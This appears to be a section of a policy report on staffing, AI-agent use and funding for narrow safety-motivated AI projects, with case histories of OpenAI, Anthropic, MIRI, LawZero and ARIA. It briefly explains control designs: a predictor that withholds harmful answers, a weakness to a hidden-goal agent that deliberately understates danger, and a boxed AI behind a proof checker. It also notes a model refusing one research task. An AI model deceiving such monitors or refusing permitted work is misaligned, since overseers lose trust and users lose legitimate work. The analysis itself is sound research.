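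## Researchers, pay and AI research agents

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares. A narrow project that can't offer investors a share of future profits can't offer researchers one either, so it has to compete on salary alone, unless AI can do much of the work or the task needs people the labs don't want.

### What the labs pay

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. The average covers roughly 4,000 people, many of whom don't do research, and excludes salaries.

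A few people get far more. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years to join its new superintelligence group. He said no. According to The New York Times, Meta then doubled the offer and he accepted.

Labs also pay people to stay. In August 2025 OpenAI gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, spread over two years.

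Safety organisations pay much less than frontier labs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has advertised technical jobs at roughly $250,000 to $450,000 a year. The UK's AISI has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $190,000 at the top of the range).

| Pay level | Basis | 50 researchers for a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | average stock award, without salary | $75 million |
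| METR | advertised salary range | $12.5 million to $22.5 million |
| AISI | top advertised salary | $9.5 million |

### Where people move

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At 80% retention, a lab with 1,000 researchers would lose 200 of them within two years, four times as many as a 50-person project needs.

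Many of those who leave go to another lab. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic was the smaller company and was hiring quickly, so some imbalance was inevitable, but ratios this large suggest that many people preferred Anthropic.

Experienced researchers also cluster in a few places. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the world's top AI researchers worked for American organisations in 2022. About 12% worked in China, 8% in the UK and 8% in continental Europe. The data counts people who publish at highly selective conferences, so it misses anyone whose employer keeps their work secret.

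Several EU countries have more AI experts per person than the United States, but these experts are spread across many small centres. A European project could recruit people who don't want to move to California. It would still struggle to fill senior posts, because the EU has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy, according to Negele and colleagues.

### Whether a mission makes up for the pay

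Supporters of safety projects argue that some researchers will accept much less money for work they believe in. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep their shares. After leaving, Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI.

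Others have made similar moves. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind and became chief scientist at AISI. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

But many of the best-known people who left over safety joined or founded another company. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, then moved to Thinking Machines about six months later. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

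These choices weaken the case for relying on a mission to attract researchers, because a frontier lab can have one too. At Anthropic, Leike could work on alignment using some of the world's most capable models and a large supply of chips, and also receive valuable shares. A narrow project has to persuade someone like him that its task matters more than safety research inside a lab. It probably has a better chance with people who think the labs should not be building these systems.

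Researchers' personal wealth may help a one-task project recruit them. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares. Someone who has made $10 million can afford to work for a METR salary, and Anthropic's planned stock market listing could put many more people in that position. Nobody has counted how many of them would take such a job, and the departures reported in the news are a poor guide to what most researchers do.

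### How many people one task needs

The number of authors on a paper gives a rough idea of the size of the team behind a system:

| System | Task | Named authors |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | puzzles | 1 |
| BloombergGPT | financial text | 9 |
| GraphCast | weather | 18 |
| AlphaFold 2 | protein structure | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 | general | more than 3,000 |

Author lists leave out the people who built the chips and the underlying software, and the biologists who filled the protein archive. Customs for listing authors also differ, and the Gemini list includes people who did little of the research. Even so, the specialised teams were small enough that a narrow project could hire one of similar size. Safe Superintelligence is trying to build something much more general with about 50 people. FutureSearch could publicly confirm only two of them as former senior staff of the three biggest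 labs.

The kind of expertise a project needs depends on the task. AlphaFold 2 needed a few people who understood both proteins and neural networks. John Jumper, who led the team, had trained in physics and theoretical chemistry and had simulated proteins before he joined DeepMind. Without that background, the team might not have known which facts about geometry and evolution to build into the network, and biologists alone could not have designed it.

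Brain mapping depends less on machine-learning researchers. The fruit fly map took decades of human labour, and the small networks that proofread mouse tissue well are standard designs. A mapping project mostly needs microscopists, chemists and trained proofreaders, who are paid much less than machine-learning researchers. The US National Institutes of Health sets a minimum of about $62,000 a year for the new postdoctoral researchers it supports. At that rate, one average OpenAI stock award would pay about 24 of them for a year.

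Proving software correct requires a different kind of specialist. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the whole effort took around 20 person-years, mostly from experts in formal proof. Frontier labs now want these experts too, because they train models on proofs. A project on molecular machines would have the hardest time planning its staff, because nobody knows which skills are needed to build them.

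### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A research agent is an AI system that does research tasks such as writing code and running experiments with little supervision. Agents could make up for the project's shortage of staff, but the labs have them too. There is now some evidence of how much agents help a lab.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

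METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

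METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check this guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If that is right, the labs know things about speeding up research that a narrow project will have to work out for itself.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

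Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, has estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She attributes progress partly to better methods and partly to more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She allows for a range of 2 to 3.

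Better methods in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If the compute for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra roughly guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated a twelvefold gain.

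*My picture of the present in AI* used the same reasoning to reach a much lower estimate earlier. It put the gain in engineering speed at 1.6 times but the gain in overall progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is one part of research labour and labour is one input among several. METR's measurement suggests that AI now helps much more, but with a fixed number of chips, progress still grows only with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the progress.

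### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI has measured agents on the work that its own researchers give them. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, it grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need and estimated how often agents finished them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

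| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% success rate on short tasks may not apply to all the short tasks in the lab. But that rate doubled in seven months, and the success rate on longer tasks rose even faster.

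An earlier OpenAI figure is easier to misread. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its staff work. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI added up the hours its agents ran and divided by eight. The figure therefore includes the time agents spent on work that failed.

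Researchers' use of AI is growing quickly. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In the November report, the median was $2,400 a day. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### TasteVal

Research also requires judgement about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement separately from coding. The model under test, called the Researcher, could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments for every participant.

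The eight open-ended tasks included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the details secret so that developers could not train on them. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to read the relevant research beforehand. The experts worked under the same limits and also relied on Opus 4.8 for coding.

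Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time each model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score on the task. If the human needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true advantage could be small.

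The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace has not increased. Models' speed at reaching an expert's result seems to be improving faster than their ability to surpass it.

The tasks also suit AI because every experiment gives a score within hours. A biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow and then get an ambiguous answer. TasteVal is therefore better evidence of how useful AI would be to a project that proves software correct than to one that maps brains. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks. It might refuse a safety project's work too, if the research resembled something that Anthropic had trained the model to avoid.

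### Thirty million dollars of AI a year

If a project's researchers used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, 50 of them working 250 days a year would cost

50 × 250 × $2,400 = $30 million

This is more than their salaries would total at the top of METR's range. If all 50 used AI agents as much as OpenAI's heaviest users do, the bill would be about $288 million, nearly as much as Periodic Labs raised at its launch.

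A lab pays less for the same work, because the $2,400 customers pay is more than the model costs to run. If running it costs 30 to 40 cents per dollar of list price, a range like the one assumed earlier for Anthropic, the lab would pay $9 million to $12 million. The project could save money by using open-weight models for routine work, though these are some months behind the frontier.

A one-task project might also need far fewer people. Ten researchers who used AI at the same rate would spend $6 million a year on it, and the project could buy that AI use without hiring anyone away from Anthropic.

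### Whether agents widen the gap

Agents help a small project most with the skills it can't hire. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's teams use agents to fix infrastructure problems that once required specialists. A biology project could do the same instead of competing for engineers who earn millions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models on sale are also getting better at this kind of work. Opus 5.5, which beat the experts in TasteVal, is available to anyone who can pay for it.

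A lab, however, has models that nobody else can use yet. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump, but that the acceleration is much clearer once Anthropic's internal models are included. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that labs run their AI with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. A project that spent $30 million a year would be no ordinary user, but Anthropic spends that much on compute in total about every seven hours.

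If a project and a lab both become three times as productive, the lab's relative lead stays the same. But a project with only one task has a fixed amount of work, which it can now finish in a third of the time. This helps the project even though the lab gains as much or more.

But the project's deadline also gets closer if frontier labs speed up. Suppose a project needs four years, and its founders expect frontier labs to build something dangerous after another four years of progress at the old rate. If the labs now progress twice as fast, the project has two years. Suppose also that rented agents give the project ten times the labour, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, while its supply of chips stays the same. If all of its work is on computers, the project becomes about 3.2 times as fast and finishes in 15 months.

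If half of a four-year project is laboratory work that agents can't speed up, the project still takes more than two and a half years and misses the deadline. Even if agents did the rest instantly, the laboratory work would take two years, which is all the time available. Agents therefore improve the prospects of a project to prove software secure. They may well worsen the prospects of one that has to map brains or build molecular machines, unless frontier labs slow down or robots speed up the laboratory work.

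## Safety-motivated projects and who paid for them

Five organisations concerned with the safety of advanced AI have already had to find money, chips and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic became frontier labs. MIRI stopped trying to build anything. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, and Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government agency ARIA, now depend mostly on public money.

### OpenAI, from donations to investors

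OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. They worried that Google, which already owned DeepMind, would otherwise control the technology alone. Emails released during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI describe its early finances in unusual detail.

A month before OpenAI was announced, Musk told his co-founders to give a figure much bigger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. They announced $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI says it eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

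OpenAI's first problem was staff. On the day it was announced, Sam Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. Over the next few months, Musk advised paying whatever it took to get the best people. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing for that year.

Compute soon became more important to OpenAI. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget, while DeepMind spent about $440 million in total. That year OpenAI's founders tried to work out how much compute AGI would take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

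OpenAI's founders agreed to set up a company that could take investment, but disagreed about who should run it. OpenAI says Musk wanted majority ownership, control of the board and to be chief executive, and later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. He left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" and had a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change.

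In March 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, created a company under its control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, about seven times what donors had given in total.

People fighting over control wrote many of these emails, so their accounts of each other's motives deserve some suspicion. But both sides agreed that they needed billions a year. They reasoned that they had to match Google's spending because they wanted to build the same general AI. A project with a different goal wouldn't necessarily need that much.

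### Anthropic's case for selling a product

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and its first investors included many people who shared their concerns about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety work, led a round of $124 million in 2021. In 2022 the company raised another $580 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a large donor to similar causes at the time of the investment.

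Anthropic explained its strategy in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. It argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, and that some safety methods need a capable model to work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Safety researchers therefore need frontier models and the money to pay for them.

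The essay acknowledged that this could speed up the race it was meant to make safer. Anthropic held back a version of Claude in 2022, then released it in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had started a rush of competing products. TechCrunch reported the following month on a pitch to investors in which the company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a much stronger model. The pitch suggested that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch up.

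Anthropic solved its funding problem, and customers now pay for most of its growth. It is harder to judge whether this made the world safer, because the same sales made Anthropic one of the fastest competitors in the AI race.

The argument that safety researchers must train frontier models themselves is also weaker than it was in 2021. A small team can now download a model that trails the best public ones by a few months and study its internals. The team still can't study the labs' unreleased models, where new dangers would probably appear first.

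### MIRI's abandoned research

MIRI was founded in 2000 and has usually spent only a few million dollars a year. In 2017 it started a mostly secret research programme to find a way to build AI that was easier to understand than deep learning. It hired software engineers as well as mathematicians, and hoped to build a system just capable enough for a pivotal act.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this research had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI had run out of technical plans it believed in. A few months later an anonymous donor gave it cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, gave another $4.3 million, which left MIRI with more money than ever.

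In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work and parted ways with its remaining team working on the mathematical theory of agents. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in 2025 arguing for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. That December MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

MIRI is the closest thing to a direct test of the view that a small team with a better idea wins. Its researchers defined the pivotal act and wanted one most, but they tried to design a system for it and gave up. One failure doesn't refute the view, especially since few outsiders saw the research.

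### LawZero's money

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reports that the first donors gave nearly $30 million, which Bengio expected to fund a staff of 15 for about 18 months. A grant from the Gates Foundation helped raise the total to more than $35 million by that August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025).

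That was enough to hire researchers but not to train large models. By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and was asking the Canadian government to help pay for more people and compute. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, hoped to have 100 staff within a year and eventually well over 300 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, the same day Safe Superintelligence announced its deal with Nvidia.

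Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million) to LawZero on 16 September, according to LawZero. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office, more researchers and a dedicated computing facility in Canada. The commitment came about three months before LawZero's original donations were due to run out. It was about six times everything LawZero had raised by August 2025, but only as much as Anthropic spends on compute in about two days.

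### What LawZero is building

LawZero's design, called Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true but has no goals of its own. A separate program can use those estimates to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. Although the design gives up autonomy, it is not narrow in subject, because the predictor is supposed to answer questions about almost anything.

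The design differs from ordinary language models in two ways. First, the developers would label most training text as claims that someone made, so the system would learn "this author claimed that X" and would have to infer whether X is true. It would then treat an author's wish to avoid death as a fact about the author, whereas an ordinary model might learn to imitate the wish. Second, training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, including its influence on people, unlike training on users' approval, which can teach a model to flatter them.

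*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's main result so far, proves that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely harm would be than if it gave no answer, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. The predictor could cause a disaster only if it consistently understated the danger across many questions.

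As a simplified example, suppose a disaster would happen only if 20 particular answers all understated a danger, and each had a 10% chance of doing so by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. An agent with a hidden goal could make all 20 errors on purpose, so the argument holds only if training never favours such a pattern.

The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the larger systems that developers might build around the predictor. It also assumes a program that can label text correctly, and Bengio and colleagues specify only what that program must do. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the experiments that would test these assumptions are still proposals. LawZero's list of experimental work includes a study showing that existing open-weight models can often identify the sentence at which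 researchers disturbed their internal activity. The study helps researchers examine whether a model can tell that it is in training, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

Labelling the data may be affordable. Generating 57 billion tokens cost about $108,000 in the earlier estimate for Nvidia's programming system. At that price, a language model could rewrite 10 trillion tokens once for about $19 million. It is harder to tell whether the finished predictor would be good enough to judge a frontier model's actions. The proof doesn't establish competitive accuracy, which rests on a separate argument with its own assumptions.

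LawZero's first product would probably be a guardrail for other companies' models. Ramadori told Patriquin that he would celebrate if those models became so safe that nobody needed to buy the guardrail. That attitude is reasonable for a non-profit with a single aim, but a company with shareholders could hardly take it.

### ARIA's planned £18 million team

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is the clearest case of a safety project changing course because frontier labs were moving too fast. The programme began in 2024 with £59 million (about $78 million) to build a "gatekeeper" that would let people use a powerful AI without having to trust it.

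To build a controller for a power grid, for example, experts would use ordinary AI assistants to help them write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of safe operation. A stronger AI, confined to a secure computer, would design the controller and prove that it met the definition. The controller could leave the secure computer only after a simple, trusted program had checked the proof. The proof could be worthless in practice if the model of the grid was wrong, so much of the work was on better ways to write and check such models.

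ARIA wanted one organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the first call for proposals, set out a plan to copy a frontier model and fine-tune it in several ways:

- to help write mathematical models of real systems, including what is uncertain about them
- to reason from those models without contradicting itself
- to prove that a plan is safe, or estimate the chance that it isn't
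- to train controllers, each with a safer backup that takes over if the safety check fails

In the call, ARIA also described a claim by sceptics that it hoped to disprove. They said that even if someone could define safety precisely, training an AI whose solutions provably met the definition would not be economically competitive. In Hubinger's terms, ARIA was proposing to spend £18 million to test training competitiveness.

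Up to five small teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The winner would then work through 2026 and 2027. It had to be a non-profit based in Britain and find at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect their governance and security to be strong enough. Applicants had up to 10 pages for their technical plans and up to 40 for questions about the organisation. ARIA expected the team to protect most of its inventions as trade secrets, according to its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*.

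These safeguards made sense for a team that might produce dangerous software, but they took time. The first call appeared in April 2025, nine months before the main work would start. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the compute used in frontier training runs more than triples in nine months.

Half of the £18 million budget would pay for about 31 researchers for two years at the top salary that AISI has advertised. The other half, about $12 million, would pay for roughly 180 fine-tuning runs like the one for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. The budget was small, but it was enough for the team to adapt a good model many times, as long as somebody else kept supplying the model.

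### Why ARIA stopped the selection

David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, which was consistent with METR's measurements. He now thought that general models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million team was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team was worth much less.

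The decision came close to the 1 October application deadline. Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose no team. ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

ARIA had anticipated this possibility when it asked applicants to predict how ordinary AI progress would affect their results and reserved the right to fund nobody. Cancelling early was probably better than spending two years fine-tuning models that the next release would overtake, as happened to OpenAI's own programming system.

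However, ARIA cancelled the work because of a forecast, before any team had done it, so there are no results to compare with what general models achieved unaided. ARIA also didn't disprove the sceptics. It found that a safety project could expect to get much of its machine learning from frontier labs, but it didn't show that a safe system can compete with those labs.

### What ARIA funds now

ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs, according to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, as director. ARIA's main page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists £22 million in funding for eight new cybersecurity projects. The figures for the original tools and applications come from two similar funding notices by Innovate UK Business Connect, one of them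 titled *ARIA*.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | £14.2 million for software and interfaces, plus grants for theory | larger, with the £18 million added |
| Machine learning | £1 million for planning, then £18 million for one team | main award cancelled |
| Applications | £5.4 million for a first phase with about ten teams, then finished products for fields such as energy and transport | first phase continued, second cancelled; £22 million for cybersecurity |

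The tools are for AI agents as much as for people. Existing proof software is designed for a person writing one proof at a time. ARIA wants many agents to search for proofs in parallel, with a database that accepts a new claim only if its proof is valid. People would concentrate on defining safety, because even a perfect proof doesn't protect anyone if the definition is wrong.

The cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA also has a rolling call for more teams, offering each £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA says each team works in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of experts attacks whatever the team has proved secure. Short cycles let a team switch to a better model several times a year, which would be harder under a fixed two-year plan.

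This kind of work has a precedent in an American military research programme, where verified software, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Verifying seL4 took around 20 person-years, so AI could help a great deal if it made such proofs take much less work.

ARIA has lowered its programme's ambitions from changing how everyone uses AI to contributing one defence among many. The programme was originally meant to build agreement that the most powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely and concentrates on making society harder to attack. ARIA also says that AI progress disproved its assumption that dangerous models might not become openly available.

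The project also depends on frontier labs more than before. Ammann says it is an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The tools are open source, and Dalrymple expects labs to use them to train better models, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. He considers this good for both sides, because the improved models would use the tools more effectively. The same training could also make general models more capable in other ways.

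### Five unusual cases

These five are a poor sample for estimating a narrow project's chances. They are well known, and famous founders helped most of them raise money. Projects that failed to find their first donor left few documents. OpenAI and Anthropic also started when a competitive general model cost far less than it does now, so a new group would need more money to repeat their early years.

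Most of the safety-motivated projects were also broader than one task. OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build general AI, MIRI studied how to make it safe, and LawZero's predictor covers every subject. ARIA's cybersecurity projects come closest to being one-task projects, but most of their work is still to come. These histories are therefore better evidence about how safety projects are funded than about whether a one-task project needs less compute, data and researchers.

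### How much money is available

Philanthropy for AI safety was small until recently. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* suggests that it totaled a little over $100 million in 2024. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which manages much of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. That total would not have covered Marblestone and Payne's $150 million plan to map five mammal brains.

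Much larger sums now exist on paper:

| Source | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | for health and for protection against AI risks, with no deadline |
| Anthropic's founders | roughly $40 billion | pledges, at the company's value in February 2026 |
| Canada and Germany, for LawZero | up to US$215 million | for one organisation |
| UK AI Security Institute | about $88 million a year | mostly for its own staff and research |
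| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $78 million | ends in 2027 |

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owned about 26% of the company in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year across medicine, the economic effects of AI, protection against AI risks and community programmes, so only part of the money will go to AI safety.

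Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes has put each founder's stake at a little under 2%. If each owns 1.8%, their combined stake would be worth $48 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, and 80% of that is about $38 billion. Employees have pledged shares worth billions more, some of which Anthropic matches. The donors can choose causes other than AI safety, and the shares can fall in value before anyone sells them.

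Even 1% of the founders' pledges would be nearly $400 million, so a narrow project that needs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars may find donors much more easily than it could have two years ago.

A pivotal act would be harder to fund, because so much of this wealth is in shares of frontier labs. A project that stopped those labs from building more powerful AI would destroy much of the wealth that was funding it. Some donors might accept that, particularly if they had already sold their shares. The OpenAI Foundation would be in a stranger position, because it controls OpenAI and could order the company to stop instead of paying a project to stop it.

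Governments also make smaller grants. The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AISI, offers researchers up to C$1.8 million each, along with computing time and introductions to private investors, according to the Government of Canada (2025). A grant of that size would fund a few people for a year or two, which suits a pilot study better than a whole project.

### The price of a Manhattan Project

Advocates of a large state effort often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Most of this went to factories that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. An AI project would probably also spend far more on industrial equipment than on scientists.

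The C$300 million for LawZero and ARIA's £59 million together come to about 1% of that $30 billion. Even $30 billion is no longer a large sum in frontier AI, since Anthropic spends that much on compute in about nine months.

Share of the economy may be a better comparison. At its peak, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of American output, which would now be about $120 billion a year. OpenAI has projected spending almost exactly that amount on research compute in 2028. The United States could still outspend any one lab, but it would need a wartime level of commitment just to match OpenAI's plans.

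Most narrow tasks don't need resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The comparison matters mainly for a project that has to build its own frontier-scale model, or for one like molecular manufacturing that may have to create a new industry.

### For and against state funding

Governments are the natural funders of safety work that has no commercial buyer. They already pay for defence and basic science, and don't need a project to make a profit. They also paid for much of the Protein Data Bank, which made AlphaFold possible. Its data took 50 years and billions of dollars to produce, and few investors would have funded that because anyone can download the results.

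Governments can also supply things that money alone can't buy, such as secure facilities, intelligence about foreign projects and legal authority. Disabling other people's chips would be a serious crime for a private group, but a government could make it legal, at least in its own country.

State money comes with national aims, however. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists "sovereign" AI alongside secure AI as a goal of the two countries' cooperation. LawZero will build its computing facility in Canada and open an office in Germany. ARIA required its machine-learning team to be in Britain. These conditions are tolerable, but they make it harder to hire the best people and rent the cheapest chips. LawZero also said it chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but doing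 so will be harder with two governments as its main funders.

Public agencies are often slow too, although ARIA is a partial exception. Its selection process was due to take most of a year, but its managers cancelled it after a couple of conversations. A government department with less freedom might have awarded the £18 million anyway.

A more serious danger is that a state might want powerful AI more than safety. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI because of competition with China. If a safety project relied on the same officials, they could redirect its system or its whole budget to that competition.

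Rival states would also react to some safety projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would not wait while the United States built a superintelligence that could dominate it, and might sabotage the project first. A state-funded pivotal act could give rivals the same motive, because a system that could destroy every GPU would threaten every country that owns some. Rivals would have little reason to sabotage verified software or a public brain map, which they could use too.

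State funding therefore suits modest defences best. For a pivotal act, a government may be the only funder with enough money and authority, but its involvement could start the conflict the project was supposed to prevent. A government that wanted to stop dangerous AI could also begin without building a new system, by restricting large training runs at home and negotiating with other countries to do the same, as MIRI now recommends.
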